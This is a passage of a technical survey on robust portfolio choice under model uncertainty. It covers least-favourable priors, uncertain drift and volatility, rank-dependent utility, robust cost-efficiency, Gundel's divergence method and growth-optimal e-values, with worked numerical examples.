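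The first row's drift of 3% applies to every risk-averse investor. With logarithmic utility the holding is 50%, and with $\gamma=5$ it is 10%. An ordinary investor with $\gamma=5$ who trusts the midpoint also holds 25%, so an observer could mistake this caution for stronger risk aversion. Aboussalah obtains a similar equivalence from a limit $c$ on the relative entropy between the true model and the estimated one over $T$ years. The worst case then lowers the drift by a constant $\sigma\sqrt{2c/T}$, and the investor holds no stock once $\sqrt{2c/T}$ reaches the estimated Sharpe ratio. Over ten years, a limit of 0.1125 lowers the drift by 3 percentage points, the distance from the midpoint to the bottom of the first range.

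With several stocks, the shape of the set of drifts determines which holdings shrink most. Biagini and Pınar studied an ellipsoid around the estimated drifts whose shape matches the covariance matrix of returns. The drift in this set nearest the riskless rate lies on the line from the estimate to the riskless rate, so all holdings shrink by the same proportion. If $H$ is the length of the estimated $\theta$ and $\kappa$ is the radius of the set in the same units, every holding is $1-\kappa/H$ times its value without uncertainty when $\kappa<H$, and zero when $\kappa\ge H$. The first row shows the case of one stock with $\kappa=0.15$ and $H=0.25$, where the holding falls from 62.5% to 25%.

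As in the earlier no-trade results, the zero holding doesn't require a complete market. Sass and Westphal (2019), in *Robust Utility Maximizing Strategies under Model Uncertainty and their Convergence*, prove that it is optimal for power and logarithmic utility whenever the uncertainty set allows every stock's drift to equal the riskless rate. But the riskless rate must be known. Sass and Westphal cite work by Lin and Riedel in which investors who are very uncertain about interest rates put all their money in risky assets.

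### The robust investor does not learn

The investor in the first row acts on a drift of 3% whatever the stock does, and would do so even after a century of returns averaging 9%. This is understandable when the set allows the drift to change at any moment, since past returns are then no certain guide to future ones. But the plan is the same if the investor knows that the drift is constant, because this smaller set also contains the measure with a constant drift of 3%. A least-favourable measure remains least favourable in any smaller set that contains it.

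*Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) criticises this consequence when the drift is unknown but fixed. If the range includes zero excess return, the robust investor never buys the stock, even if a positive excess return seems more likely. An investor who instead minimises the largest possible regret has to learn, because the plan must approach the best one for the true drift, whatever it is. The drawback of learning is that protection against model errors fades over time.

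Another remedy is to start from a prior distribution for the fixed drift and allow for errors in that prior. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025) places a single uncertainty set around the prior instead of a separate set around the drift at each date. The resulting portfolio reacts to prices, as an ordinary Bayesian investor's would. However, the approach is not time consistent, so an investor who solved the robust problem again at a later date might not want to follow the original plan.

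### When volatility or the nearest drift is random

Schied's preprint left open whether the theorem extends to a volatility that depends on the current stock price. According to Föllmer and colleagues, the version published in 2005 gives examples in which no least-favourable measure exists because the volatility or the nearest drift is random. A low drift and a high volatility both reduce what an investor can achieve, but a measure that makes one more likely may make the other less likely.

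A simplified two-stage market illustrates the conflict. In the first stage the stock rises or falls, each with a state price of 1/2, and the investor believes the chance of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6. In the second stage the stock follows the Black–Scholes model for a year with a known excess return of 4%. Its volatility is 10% after a rise and 40% after a fall, so the Sharpe ratio is 0.4 after a rise and 0.1 after a fall.

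The nearest measure to the prices in the first stage gives a rise a chance of 0.5, which leaves the investor nothing to gain from betting on it. But a slightly lower chance makes the profitable second stage less likely. It also lets the investor gain by betting on a fall, though for a small change this gain is much smaller than the loss. The worst chance $p$ of a rise therefore lies below 0.5. For an investor with constant relative risk aversion $\gamma$, minimising the best attainable expected utility gives

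$$\frac{p}{1-p}=e^{-0.075/\gamma}.$$

| Relative risk aversion | Least-favourable chance of a rise |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (square root) | 0.463 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 0.481 |
| 2 | 0.491 |

For less risk-averse investors, the second stage matters more and the worst case is further from 0.5. A universal measure would have to be the worst case for all three investors, but their worst cases differ, so none exists.

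The difficulty comes from the random Sharpe ratio, not from the random volatility itself. If the excess return after a fall were 16%, the Sharpe ratio would be 0.4 in both cases, and the measure with a chance of 0.5 would be least favourable for everyone. The price ratio would then depend only on the random fluctuations in the second stage, whose distribution is the same under every measure in the set.

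Föllmer and colleagues also point to a related trade-off in Hernández-Hernández and Schied's *Robust utility maximization in a stochastic factor model*, where an outside factor drives the volatility, the interest rate and the long-term trend of the stock. Hernández-Hernández and Schied solve the robust problem for a family of power utilities through a partial differential equation, without relying on a universal measure.

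### Uncertain volatility

If an investor also doubts the volatility, the definition of a least-favourable measure no longer applies. The sum of squared returns over ever shorter intervals converges to $\sigma^2T$, so in the model the price path determines the volatility exactly. A measure with a volatility of 15% and one with 25% are therefore mutually singular, meaning that they assign probability one to sets of paths with no path in common. Each volatility has its own pricing measure, and no single $P^*$ assigns probability zero to the same events as every measure in the set. An option also no longer has a single price, because the cost of producing its payoff depends on the volatility.

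*Duality Theory for Robust Utility Maximisation* (2020) found only one earlier duality theory for such sets in continuous time, and it required a bounded utility function. According to *Utility Maximization under Model Uncertainty in Discrete Time* (2013), that earlier work also proved a minimax result and the existence of a worst-case measure.

Explicit answers exist for logarithmic and power utility. *Robust Utility Maximization with Lévy Processes* (Neufeld and Nutz, 2015) lets the drift, the variance and the distribution of jumps vary over time and depend on past prices, within a fixed convex set. It proves that the best plan keeps a constant share of wealth in each stock, under some conditions on the size of the jumps and the permitted holdings. If the set is also compact, there is a saddle point in which the worst-case model has a constant drift, variance and jump rate, even though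 the set contains many models in which they change at random.

Without jumps, the calculation reduces to the formula for the growth rate. With an excess return $b$ and variance $c$, an investor who holds the share $w$ gets

$$wb-\tfrac12\gamma c\,w^2$$

above the riskless rate. If $w$ is positive, the worst case is the lowest $b$ and the highest $c$. Take again a drift between 3% and 9%, with $r=1\%$ and $\gamma=2$, but let the volatility lie anywhere between 15% and 25%. The robust investor acts on a drift of 3% and a volatility of 25%, and holds 16% in the stock instead of 25%. This worst case is the same for every $\gamma$, because the best attainable growth rate above the riskless rate is $b^2/(2\gamma c)$, which is lowest where the Sharpe ratio is lowest.

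The reduction to an ordinary problem is weaker here than in Schied's theorem, however, because plans can tie if they differ only on paths that have probability zero under the worst-case measure. Suppose an ordinary investor who is certain that the volatility is 25% plans to hold 16%, but to borrow and hold 500% if the first day's price path reveals a volatility of 20%. This plan is optimal under the worst-case measure, but if the volatility really is 20% and the drift 3%, it is about as good as losing wealth at a continuously compounded rate of 89% a year. Neufeld and Nutz note that the optimal wealth is unique only on paths that are possible under the worst-case model.

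The worst-case model may not be unique either. If every excess return in the set is zero or negative and the investor cannot sell short, the best plan is to hold no stock. Every model with constant parameters is then a worst case, because none of them affects an investor who holds only cash.

Neufeld and Nutz also work out an example with jumps, in which the stock price occasionally doubles. For an investor with logarithmic utility, the worst case combines the lowest drift, the highest variance and the highest jump rate. A higher jump rate is worse because the drift in this example already includes the jumps' average contribution, so more of the same average return depends on rare doublings. With a lowest excess return of 8%, a highest volatility of 20% and at most one doubling in 50 years on average, the optimal holding is 169% of wealth, compared with 200% without jumps.

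Whether the answer is this simple depends on the problem as well as on the set. *Good Deal Hedging and Valuation under Combined Uncertainty about Drift and Volatility* (2017) considers an investor who hedges a claim in an incomplete market, and gives no closed formula for the worst-case volatility when the drift is non-zero.

### Investors who must hold stocks

A restriction on the portfolio can make the worst-case drift depend on risk aversion even if the volatility is known. Sass and Westphal study investors who must keep a fixed share of their wealth in stocks, as the rules of some mutual funds require. Such investors cannot buy every payoff at its price under $P^*$, so Schied's theorem doesn't apply. For power and logarithmic utility and an ellipsoid of possible drifts, Sass and Westphal first solve the adversary's problem to find the worst-case drift, then show that this drift and the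 investor's best reply to it form a saddle point.

For example, suppose an investor must put all wealth into two independent stocks with volatilities of 10% and 30%. Each has an estimated drift of 6%, and the pair of true drifts may lie anywhere within a distance $\kappa$ of the estimate. The table shows the share of wealth in the less volatile stock.

| Radius κ | Logarithmic utility | Relative risk aversion 5 |
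|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 3% | 73% | 85% |
| 30% | 54% | 65% |

At a radius of 3%, the worst-case drifts are 3.2% and 4.9% for the logarithmic investor, but 3.0% and 5.5% for the more risk-averse one. The more risk-averse investor holds more of the less volatile stock, so an adversary does more damage by lowering that stock's drift. The two investors therefore have different least-favourable priors.

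As the radius grows, both investors approach an equal split, although one stock is three times as volatile as the other. Sass and Westphal prove this limit for any number of stocks when the set is a ball, and suggest that it helps explain why equal weighting is popular. For other ellipsoids, the limit favours the stocks whose drifts the investor knows more precisely. A later extension, *Robust Utility Maximization in a Multivariate Financial Market with Stochastic Drift* (2020), covers drifts that change at random. Its uncertainty set changes over time with the investor's estimate of the current drift, and there is again a worst-case drift process and a minimax theorem.

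## Weaker orderings and preferences other than expected utility

Schied's definition compares measures by first-order dominance. Although his theorem is about risk-averse investors, second-order dominance isn't enough for all of them, because a measure that gives the right choice for every strictly concave utility function has to meet the first-order condition. Bernard and colleagues prove that a second-order condition is enough if the optimal payoff doesn't rise too steeply across the cheap states. They also extend the reduction to preferences other than expected utility.

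### Least-favourable measures for other orderings

Let $\ell=dQ_0/dP^*$ be the likelihood ratio of a candidate $Q_0$. It is the inverse of the price ratio, so it is high in states that are cheap relative to their probability. Now choose a class $\mathcal F$ of functions. The candidate is least favourable relative to $\mathcal F$ if

$$E_{Q_0}[f(\ell)]\;\le\;E_Q[f(\ell)]\qquad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F \text{ and every } Q\in\mathcal Q$$

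for which the expectations are finite. If $\mathcal F$ contains all increasing functions, this is Schied's definition. If it contains only the increasing concave ones, the comparison is by second-order dominance.

A smaller class imposes fewer inequalities, so more sets of priors contain a suitable measure, but the inequalities cover fewer payoffs. Suppose the best payoff for an ordinary investor who believes $Q_0$ is $X_0=f(\ell)$, with $f$ increasing and concave. Then $U(X_0)$ is also an increasing concave function of $\ell$, so $Q_0$ is its worst case, and $X_0$ is the robust choice by the saddle-point argument. If $f$ is convex, some other measure may give $X_0$ a lower expected utility than $Q_0$ does.

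For example, take three states that each have a price of 1/3. The set of priors contains $Q_0=(1/6,\,1/3,\,1/2)$, $Q_1=(1/12,\,1/2,\,5/12)$ and their mixtures. The likelihood ratio $\ell$ of $Q_0$ to the prices is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the three states. Compared with $Q_0$, $Q_1$ moves probability 1/12 from each outer state to the middle one, which leaves the mean of $\ell$ unchanged and reduces its spread. So $Q_0$ is least favourable in the second-order sense. It isn't universal, because $Q_1$ gives a lower probability to the third state, where $\ell$ is highest.

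No other member of the set is universal either. A universal measure would also be least favourable in the second-order sense, and the set contains at most one such measure. Because the derivative of $x\ln x$ is increasing and concave, the tangent inequality for convex divergences implies that a second-order least-favourable measure has strictly lower relative entropy than every other member.

### Risk aversion and prudence

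At the ordinary optimum, $U'(X_0)=y/\ell$ for some constant $y$, or equivalently

$$\frac{1}{U'(X_0)}=\frac{\ell}{y}.$$

The function $1/U'$ thus converts the payoff into the likelihood ratio, up to a constant. The inverse of an increasing convex function is concave, so the payoff is a concave function of $\ell$ exactly when $1/U'$ is convex. Let $a=-U''/U'$ be absolute risk aversion and $p=-U'''/U''$ absolute prudence, which measures how strongly risk makes someone save as a precaution. Differentiating twice gives

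$$\left(\frac1{U'}\right)''=\frac{-U''}{(U')^2}\,(2a-p).$$

The fraction is positive, so the test is $a\ge p/2$, meaning that risk aversion must be at least half of prudence. For constant relative risk aversion $\gamma$, $a=\gamma/x$ and $p=(\gamma+1)/x$, so the test becomes $\gamma\ge1$. The exponential utility $1-e^{-\lambda x}$ always passes, because its risk aversion and prudence both equal $\lambda$.

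The same threshold, prudence equal to twice risk aversion, appears in other problems where people respond to likelihood ratios or to uncertain risks. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2017), in *Prudence and the Convexity of Compensation Contracts*, showed that prudence above twice risk aversion is exactly the condition under which an employee's best pay schedule is more convex than the performance measure's likelihood ratio. Gollier (2002) showed that uncertainty about the distribution of a loss raises initial spending on prevention if and only if prudence is less than twice risk aversion.

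For expected utility the test is stricter than necessary, because it is enough for the *utility* of the payoff to be concave in $\ell$. The slope of $U(X_0)$ with respect to $\ell$ is proportional to $(U')^3/(-U'')$, which falls as the payoff rises exactly when $a\ge p/3$. For constant relative risk aversion this means $\gamma\ge1/2$. The table covers the market with three equally priced states, for an investor who has a budget of 1 and plans as if $Q_0$ were true. The last two columns give the plan's value as an equivalent sure amount.

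| Relative risk aversion | Payoffs | Value under $Q_0$ | Value under $Q_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.724, 1.023, 1.253 | 1.047 | 1.068 |
| 1 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1.091 | 1.118 |
| 1/2 | 0.214, 0.857, 1.929 | 1.167 | 1.167 |
| 1/3 | 0.083, 0.667, 2.25 | 1.225 | 1.174 |

With $\gamma=1/2$ the payoff is convex in $\ell$, but its utility is linear, so $Q_0$ is still a worst case. With $\gamma=1/3$ the investor bets so heavily on the cheapest state that $Q_1$ is worse than $Q_0$, so the reduction fails. This investor's problem-specific prior is about (0.153, 0.361, 0.486), and the plan based on it guarantees 1.221 instead of 1.174.

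### Uncertain drift and volatility over one period

The sufficient condition that Bernard and colleagues give for a share with final price $S$ extends to any class $\mathcal F$ of functions that is closed under composition. A measure $Q_0$ is least favourable relative to $\mathcal F$ if it makes $S$ smallest in the ordering defined by $\mathcal F$ and if $\ell=f(S)$ for some $f$ in $\mathcal F$. This is because, for any $g$ in $\mathcal F$, the composition $g\circ f$ is also in $\mathcal F$, so $g(f(S))$ has its lowest expectation under $Q_0$.

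Increasing functions meet the composition requirement, and so do increasing concave ones. The functions that define some orderings between first- and second-order dominance don't. Their slope can rise as the amount grows, but only by a limited factor, such as 2. Composing two of them can raise the slope by a factor of 4, which exceeds that limit. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (Muller and Wiesel, 2026) shows how to compute the strictest ordering in a family of this kind that still ranks two given distributions.

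The condition can handle uncertain volatility if the investor trades only once. With continuous trading, the investor could infer the volatility from the price path, but an investor who buys a payoff today and waits never uses that information. Bernard and colleagues defend the single trading date on the grounds that fixed transaction costs limit how often anyone can trade. The investor can still buy any payoff that is a function of the final share price, because call options with every strike are available.

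Suppose option prices imply that $S$ is lognormal with volatility $s=35\%$, and the interest rate is zero. The investor also believes $S$ is lognormal but is unsure of the parameters. The drift $\mu$, which sets the mean at $S_0e^{\mu}$ after one year, lies between $\mu_1=10\%$ and 20%, and the volatility $\sigma$ lies between 20% and 35%. A volatility below the level that option prices imply is plausible, since studies that Bernard and colleagues cite found this pattern in market data.

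One lognormal distribution dominates another to second order if, for every fraction $q$, the average over its worst outcomes with total probability $q$ is at least as high. This average is

$$\frac{S_0\,e^{\mu}}{q}\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)-\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. It is lowest at the lowest drift and the highest volatility. With a drift of 10%, the worst tenth of outcomes averages 57% of today's price if the volatility is 35%, and 77% if it is 20%.

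The likelihood ratio for the pair (10%, 35%) is

$$\ell=1.009\left(\frac{S}{S_0}\right)^{0.816},$$

where the exponent is $(\mu_1-r)/s^2=0.1/0.1225$. Since it lies between 0 and 1, $\ell$ is increasing and concave in the share price, and the pair is least favourable in the second-order sense. It isn't universal, because a higher volatility makes very high share prices *more* likely.

An investor with $\gamma=2$ and a budget of 1 buys the payoff $1.015\,(S/S_0)^{0.408}$. Its certainty equivalent is 1.021 in the worst case, and 1.045 if the drift is 10% but the volatility is only 20%.

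If the lowest drift were 15%, the exponent would be 1.22 and $\ell$ would be convex in the share price. An investor with square-root utility who planned for (15%, 35%) would buy a payoff whose utility is also convex in the share price. The plan would be worth 1.202 at a volatility of 35% but 1.175 at 20%, so the highest volatility would no longer be the worst case.

The 35% upper limit on volatility also matters. Under a measure with higher volatility than option prices imply, claims that pay out at very low or very high share prices are cheap relative to their probability of paying out. The likelihood ratio therefore falls and then rises as the share price increases, so the sufficient condition doesn't apply.

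Payoffs that don't always rise with the share also appear under a less extreme attitude to uncertainty. In the smooth ambiguity model, an investor attaches second-order probabilities to the measures in the set and averages a concave function of the resulting expected utilities. Chen, Vanduffel and Wilke (2025), in *Optimal payoffs under smooth ambiguity*, illustrate such payoffs in a lognormal market with uncertain drift and volatility. They also show that this investor acts like an ordinary expected-utility investor with adjusted second-order probabilities. For one form of the concave function, the adjusted probabilities are a worst case that depends on how much the investor dislikes ambiguity.

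### Rank-dependent utility and Yaari's theory

Rank-dependent utility changes the weight of an outcome according to its rank among the possible outcomes. If utilities are non-negative, its value under a measure $Q$ is

$$V_Q(X)=\int_0^\infty \varphi\big(Q[U(X)>s]\big)\,ds,$$

where $\varphi$ increases from 0 to 1 on the unit interval. With $\varphi(p)=p$ this is expected utility. A convex $\varphi$ gives less weight to the best outcomes, which represents pessimism. Yaari's theory is the case in which $U$ is linear.

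Wakker (1990), in *Under Stochastic Dominance Choquet-Expected Utility and Anticipated Utility Are Identical*, proved that rank-dependent utility is what Choquet expected utility becomes when the probabilities are known and preferences respect first-order dominance. Here the probabilities are unknown, so the robust investor maximises the lowest $V_Q(X)$ over the set. Bernard and colleagues prove two reductions to the ordinary problem of maximising $V_{Q_0}(X)$:

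- **With a universal measure.** The value $V_Q(X)$ must depend only on the distribution of $X$ under $Q$ and must respect first-order dominance. In addition, $\ell$ must have a continuous distribution under $Q_0$, and the ordinary problem must have a solution.
- **With a measure that is least favourable relative to a smaller class $\mathcal F$.** The values must respect the weaker ordering, and the ordinary problem must have a solution of the form $X_0=f(\ell)$ with $f$ in $\mathcal F$.

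In both cases the robust and ordinary problems have the same value. If $X_0=f(\ell)$ with $f$ in $\mathcal F$, then $X_0$ is smallest in the ordering under $Q_0$ and has its lowest value there. The saddle-point argument then works for $V_Q$ as it does for expected utility.

With a universal measure, the ordinary solution may not be a function of $\ell$, so the proof first reorders it, as Schied's does, to increase with $\ell$. The reordered payoff is also optimal, and the same argument applies to it. Schied also had to average the amounts in states that share a price ratio, which works only for investors who dislike risk. A continuous distribution of $\ell$ makes the averaging unnecessary, so this reduction also covers people who seek risk or overweight small chances of large gains. Second-order dominance, by contrast, requires $U$ to be concave and $\varphi$ convex.

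After the reduction, the investor has a single belief but still distorts its probabilities. If $\varphi$ is convex, the distorted value is itself the lowest expected utility over a set of measures around $Q$, so the robust rank-dependent problem is a maxmin problem with a larger set. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) uses this kind of duality for a version that penalises measures by their divergence from a reference model. *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025) shows that a Choquet version of rank-dependent utility is a worst case over rank-dependent preferences exactly when the capacity is supermodular, the lower-probability counterpart of the 2-alternating condition.

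The lognormal market has an explicit solution for $\varphi(p)=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\beta)$, where a higher $\beta$ means more pessimism. Let $\theta$ be the lowest Sharpe ratio at a volatility of 35%, which is $0.1/0.35=0.286$ over one year. An investor who believes (10%, 35%) and has constant relative risk aversion $\gamma$ buys a payoff proportional to

$$\ell^{\,(1-\beta/\theta)/\gamma}$$

if $\beta<\theta$, and holds cash otherwise. Pessimism thus has the same effect on the exponent as higher risk aversion. With $\gamma=1/2$ and $\beta=0.143$ the exponent is 1, so this investor buys the same payoff as one with logarithmic utility and no pessimism.

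If only the drift is uncertain, the lowest drift gives a universal measure and the reduction holds for every $\beta$. If the volatility is also uncertain, the payoff must be concave in $\ell$, so the exponent can be at most 1, which requires $\beta\ge(1-\gamma)\theta$. Bernard and colleagues, who consider $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, require only that $\beta$ be positive, which is not enough. With $\gamma=1/4$ and $\beta=0.02$, the exponent is 3.72. The plan's certainty equivalent is then 1.152 at a volatility of 35% but only 0.990 at 20%, so the robust investor would do better holding cash. Bernard and colleagues' conclusion does, however, hold for every positive $\beta$ if $\gamma$ is at least 1/2, because the utility of the payoff is then concave in $\ell$ even where the payoff is not.

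Under Yaari's linear utility, the investor in this market holds only cash if $\beta$ exceeds $\theta$. If $\beta$ is below $\theta$, there is no best payoff, because the investor can always do better by concentrating the budget on outcomes with higher share prices. The reduction then has no ordinary solution to start from.

### Robust cost-efficiency

Many people find it easier to describe the distribution of wealth they want than to state a utility function. If the probabilities are known, Dybvig's method finds the cheapest payoff with a given target distribution. If they are unknown, a payoff's distribution depends on the measure, and usually no payoff matches the target under every measure in the set. Bernard and colleagues therefore look for the cheapest payoff whose distribution is at least as good as the target under all of these measures, which they call robust cost-efficient.

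Let $F_0$ be the distribution function of the target and $F_\ell$ that of the likelihood ratio under $Q_0$. The solution is

$$X=F_0^{-1}\big(F_\ell(\ell)\big),$$

provided that $F_0^{-1}\circ F_\ell$ belongs to $\mathcal F$. Under $Q_0$, $F_\ell(\ell)$ is uniformly distributed, so $X$ has exactly the target distribution. Under every other measure $X$ is at least as good, because $Q_0$ makes $\ell$ smallest in the ordering. Any competing payoff must also be at least as good as the target under $Q_0$. If better distributions never cost less, no competitor is cheaper than $X$.

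For example, suppose an investor wants at least a 90% chance of having 100 in a year, the volatility is known to be 35%, and the drift is between 10% and 20%. The cheapest solution costs 84.0 and pays 100 if the share ends above 66.4% of today's price. Someone who knew that the drift was 20% could achieve the same target for 76.1 by setting the threshold at 73.4%. The robust investor pays 7.9 more, but has a 94% chance of receiving the 100 if the drift is 20%.

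With second-order dominance, $F_0^{-1}\circ F_\ell$ must be concave, so the target must have lighter tails than the likelihood ratio. In the market with uncertain drift and volatility, a lognormal target qualifies if its logarithm has a standard deviation of at most 0.286. If that standard deviation is 0.2 and the target's median is 100, the target costs 96.4 and the payoff is $97.8\,(S/S_0)^{0.571}$.

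Every robust cost-efficient payoff of this form is also optimal for some maxmin expected-utility investor, if the relevant expected utilities are finite. That investor's utility function $u$ has $u'(x)$ equal to the price ratio in the state where the payoff is $x$. The payoff is higher where the price ratio is lower, so $u'$ is decreasing and $u$ is concave. This $u$ satisfies the first-order condition for an ordinary investor who believes $Q_0$, and the reduction then makes the payoff robustly optimal. If the payoff takes only a few values, a formula with quantiles replaces this rule. For the payoff of 100 or nothing, the formula gives $u(x)=\min(x,100)$, up to a constant factor.

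Conversely, if there is a universal measure and a robust rank-dependent investor has only one best payoff, that payoff is robust cost-efficient, so some maxmin expected-utility investor with the same set of priors would buy it too. These results assume a complete market. *Cost-efficiency in Incomplete Markets* (2022) shows that, when some payoffs are unavailable, the relevant pricing measure depends on the target distribution.

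Third-order dominance breaks the argument about cost. It compares expectations only for functions that are increasing and concave and have a non-negative third derivative, which describes risk-averse people who are also prudent. Under this ordering, a better distribution can be cheaper. Bernard and colleagues' own example doesn't show this, because the distribution that should be better has a mean of 1/2 and the other a mean of 2/3, while dominance requires a mean at least as high. A different pair works:

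| Distribution | Outcomes | Mean | Variance | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| better | 1 with probability 3/4, 3 with probability 1/4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| worse | 0 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 3/4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.4 |

The costs are for a price ratio of 1.2 on states with a total probability of 3/4 and 0.4 on the rest. The better distribution's single large payment falls in the cheap states, while most of the worse one's payments of 2 must fall in expensive states. An investor who accepts anything at least as good as the worse distribution should therefore buy the better one and save 0.2, so the formula for $X$ no longer gives the cheapest choice.

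The reduction for a smaller class $\mathcal F$ still holds, because its proof does not require comparing the costs of two distributions. It applies to third-order dominance if the optimal payoff is an increasing concave function of $\ell$ with a non-negative third derivative. For constant relative risk aversion, the payoff is proportional to $\ell^{1/\gamma}$, which satisfies this condition for every $\gamma\ge1$.

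## When the measure depends on the utility function, or no measure works

Some sets of priors contain no universal measure, and weaker orderings don't always help. An investor can then look for a least-favourable prior for one utility function and one budget. Suppose three states each have a price of 1/3. The investor is certain that the first state is more likely than the second by exactly 0.5, but unsure how likely either is. The priors are

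$$Q_t=(0.6+t,\ 0.1+t,\ 0.3-2t),\qquad -0.05\le t\le 0.05.$$

With a budget of 1, the worst prior for logarithmic utility minimises relative entropy with respect to the prices and lies at $t\approx0.016$. The worst prior for square-root utility minimises the sum of squared probabilities and lies at $t\approx-0.017$. A universal measure would have to minimise both quantities, and no prior in this set does. The table gives each plan's guarantee as a sure amount.

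| Utility | Least-favourable prior | Payoffs bought | Guarantee | Guarantee if the investor uses the other prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logarithm | (0.616, 0.116, 0.268) | 1.849, 0.349, 0.803 | 1.218 | 1.169 |
| square root | (0.583, 0.083, 0.333) | 2.227, 0.045, 0.727 | 1.375 | 1.317 |

Both investors bet on the first state and receive least in the second. An adversary could hurt them by making the first state less likely or the second more likely, but not both, because the two probabilities rise and fall together. A less likely first state hurts the square-root investor more, and a more likely second state hurts the more risk-averse logarithmic investor more.

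The upper probability is 2-alternating, as it always is with three states, but the set is not its whole core. The core drops the link between the first two states and allows any probabilities within the ranges 0.55 to 0.65, 0.05 to 0.15 and 0.2 to 0.4. Its universal measure, (0.55, 0.15, 0.30), combines both kinds of harm, because it gives the first state its lowest probability and the second its highest. Enlarging the set to its core lowers the logarithmic investor's guarantee from 1.218 to 1.132, because the guarantee must then cover priors that the investor had ruled out. The plan based on the universal measure is still a good approximation for the original set, where it guarantees 1.203.

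### Gundel's method

Gundel (2005), in *Robust Utility Maximization for Complete and Incomplete Market Models*, showed how to find the least-favourable prior for a given utility function and budget. The method uses the convex conjugate of the utility function,

$$\tilde U(z)=\max_x\,[\,U(x)-xz\,],$$

which is the most that someone can gain by buying $x$ units when each unit costs $z$ in terms of utility. It follows that $U(x)\le\tilde U(z)+xz$ for all $x$ and $z$.

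Now take a prior $Q$ with price ratio $\pi=dP^*/dQ$, a payoff $X$ that costs at most $w$, and any constant $y>0$. Setting $z=y\pi$ and averaging under $Q$ gives

$$E_Q[U(X)]\;\le\;E_Q[\tilde U(y\pi)]+yw,$$

because $E_Q[\pi X]$ is the price of $X$. The two sides are equal when $X$ costs exactly $w$ and satisfies $U'(X)=y\pi$ in every state, which is the condition for an ordinary optimum. The lowest value of the right side over all $y$ is therefore the best attainable expected utility under $Q$.

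The least-favourable prior makes this value as low as possible. At the best $y$, the first term on the right is a convex divergence:

$$E_Q\!\left[\tilde U\!\left(y\,\frac{dP^*}{dQ}\right)\right]=E_{P^*}\!\left[g\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP^*}\right)\right],\qquad g(x)=x\,\tilde U(y/x).$$

We can see from the derivative of $g$ why the minimiser, $Q_0$, solves the robust problem. At $dQ_0/dP^*$, the derivative equals $U(X_0)$, where $X_0$ is the best payoff for someone who believes $Q_0$. The first-order condition for a minimum, which also appears in the proof for universal measures, is therefore $E_Q[U(X_0)]\ge E_{Q_0}[U(X_0)]$ for every prior $Q$. So $Q_0$ is the worst case for $X_0$, and the two form a saddle point. In the example with three states, the minimum lies inside the range of $t$, so the condition holds with equality. Each investor's payoff therefore has the same expected utility under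 every prior in the set.

Gundel assumes that the set of priors is convex and compact and that all the priors assign probability zero to the same events. The method also requires certain expectations to be finite, and it excludes any prior under which the investor could reach unlimited expected utility.

### The divergence for each utility function

Gundel works out three common cases. The table writes power utility in terms of relative risk aversion, $\gamma$.

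| Utility | Conjugate $\tilde U(z)$ | Quantity that the least-favourable prior minimises |
|---|---|---|
| $\ln x$ | $-\ln z-1$ | $E_Q[\ln(dQ/dP^*)]$ |
| $x^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, with $0<\gamma<1$ | $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,z^{-(1-\gamma)/\gamma}$ | $E_{P^*}[(dQ/dP^*)^{1/\gamma}]$ |
| $1-e^{-x}$ | $1-z+z\ln z$ | $E_{P^*}[\ln(dP^*/dQ)]$ |

The first and last rows are both relative entropies, with $Q$ and $P^*$ swapped. In the three-state example, an investor with the exponential utility in the last row acts on $t\approx0.037$. If $\gamma>1$, power utility is negative, and the least-favourable prior *maximises* the expectation in the second row.

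In these cases $y$ only rescales the divergence or adds a constant to it, so the prior is the same for every budget. As Föllmer and colleagues point out, the prior typically depends on the budget as well as on the utility function. One example is the utility function with conjugate $\tilde U(z)=1/z-\ln z$, which behaves like a logarithm for small amounts and like a square root for large ones. Apart from a constant, its divergence is

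$$E_Q\!\left[\ln\frac{dQ}{dP^*}\right]+\frac1y\,E_{P^*}\!\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP^*}\right)^2\right].$$

A richer investor has a lower $y$, which gives the second term more weight. With the three states above, the least-favourable $t$ is 0.016 for a budget of 0.01, 0.0015 for a budget of 1 and −0.014 for a budget of 100.

Gundel also treats the reverse problem of finding the cheapest payoff that guarantees a given expected utility. This problem leads to the same payoffs. The logarithmic investor, who can guarantee the equivalent of a sure 1.218 with a budget of 1, needs 0.821 to guarantee the equivalent of a sure 1.

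### Growth-rate-optimal tests

The link between logarithmic utility and e-values doesn't depend on a universal measure. If the alternative to $P^*$ is a set of distributions, Grünwald and co-authors look for the e-value with the highest worst-case growth rate over the set, which *Growth-Optimal E-Variables and an extension to the multivariate Csiszár-Sanov-Chernoff Theorem* (2024) calls GROW.

In the example, the GROW e-value against equal probabilities is the logarithmic investor's payoff, (1.849, 0.349, 0.803). With it, log wealth grows by an average of 0.197 per observation under every prior in the set. A test based on the square-root investor's prior would guarantee average growth of only 0.156.

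Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf study the opposite case, a set of null distributions and a single alternative $Q$. An e-value must then have an expectation of at most 1 under every null distribution, just as an affordable payoff in an incomplete market must cost no more than the budget under every pricing measure. The *reverse information projection* is the null distribution $\hat P$ closest to $Q$ in relative entropy. When it is equivalent to $Q$, *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (2024) characterises it by the condition

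$$E_Q\!\left[\frac{dP}{d\hat P}\right]\le1\quad\text{for every null distribution }P.$$

If a null distribution isn't absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, only its absolutely continuous part counts. In financial terms, the payoff $dQ/d\hat P$ costs at most 1 under every pricing measure. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a unique log-optimal e-value exists under very general conditions. The projection may have total probability below 1, as can also happen in incomplete markets.

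Other utility functions have a statistical counterpart too. *Optimal e-variables under constraints* (2026) considers a set of null distributions and a set of alternatives that together have a least-favourable pair. For any increasing concave utility function, the best e-value for the pair is also best for the two sets if that e-value never falls as the pair's likelihood ratio rises.

### Incomplete markets

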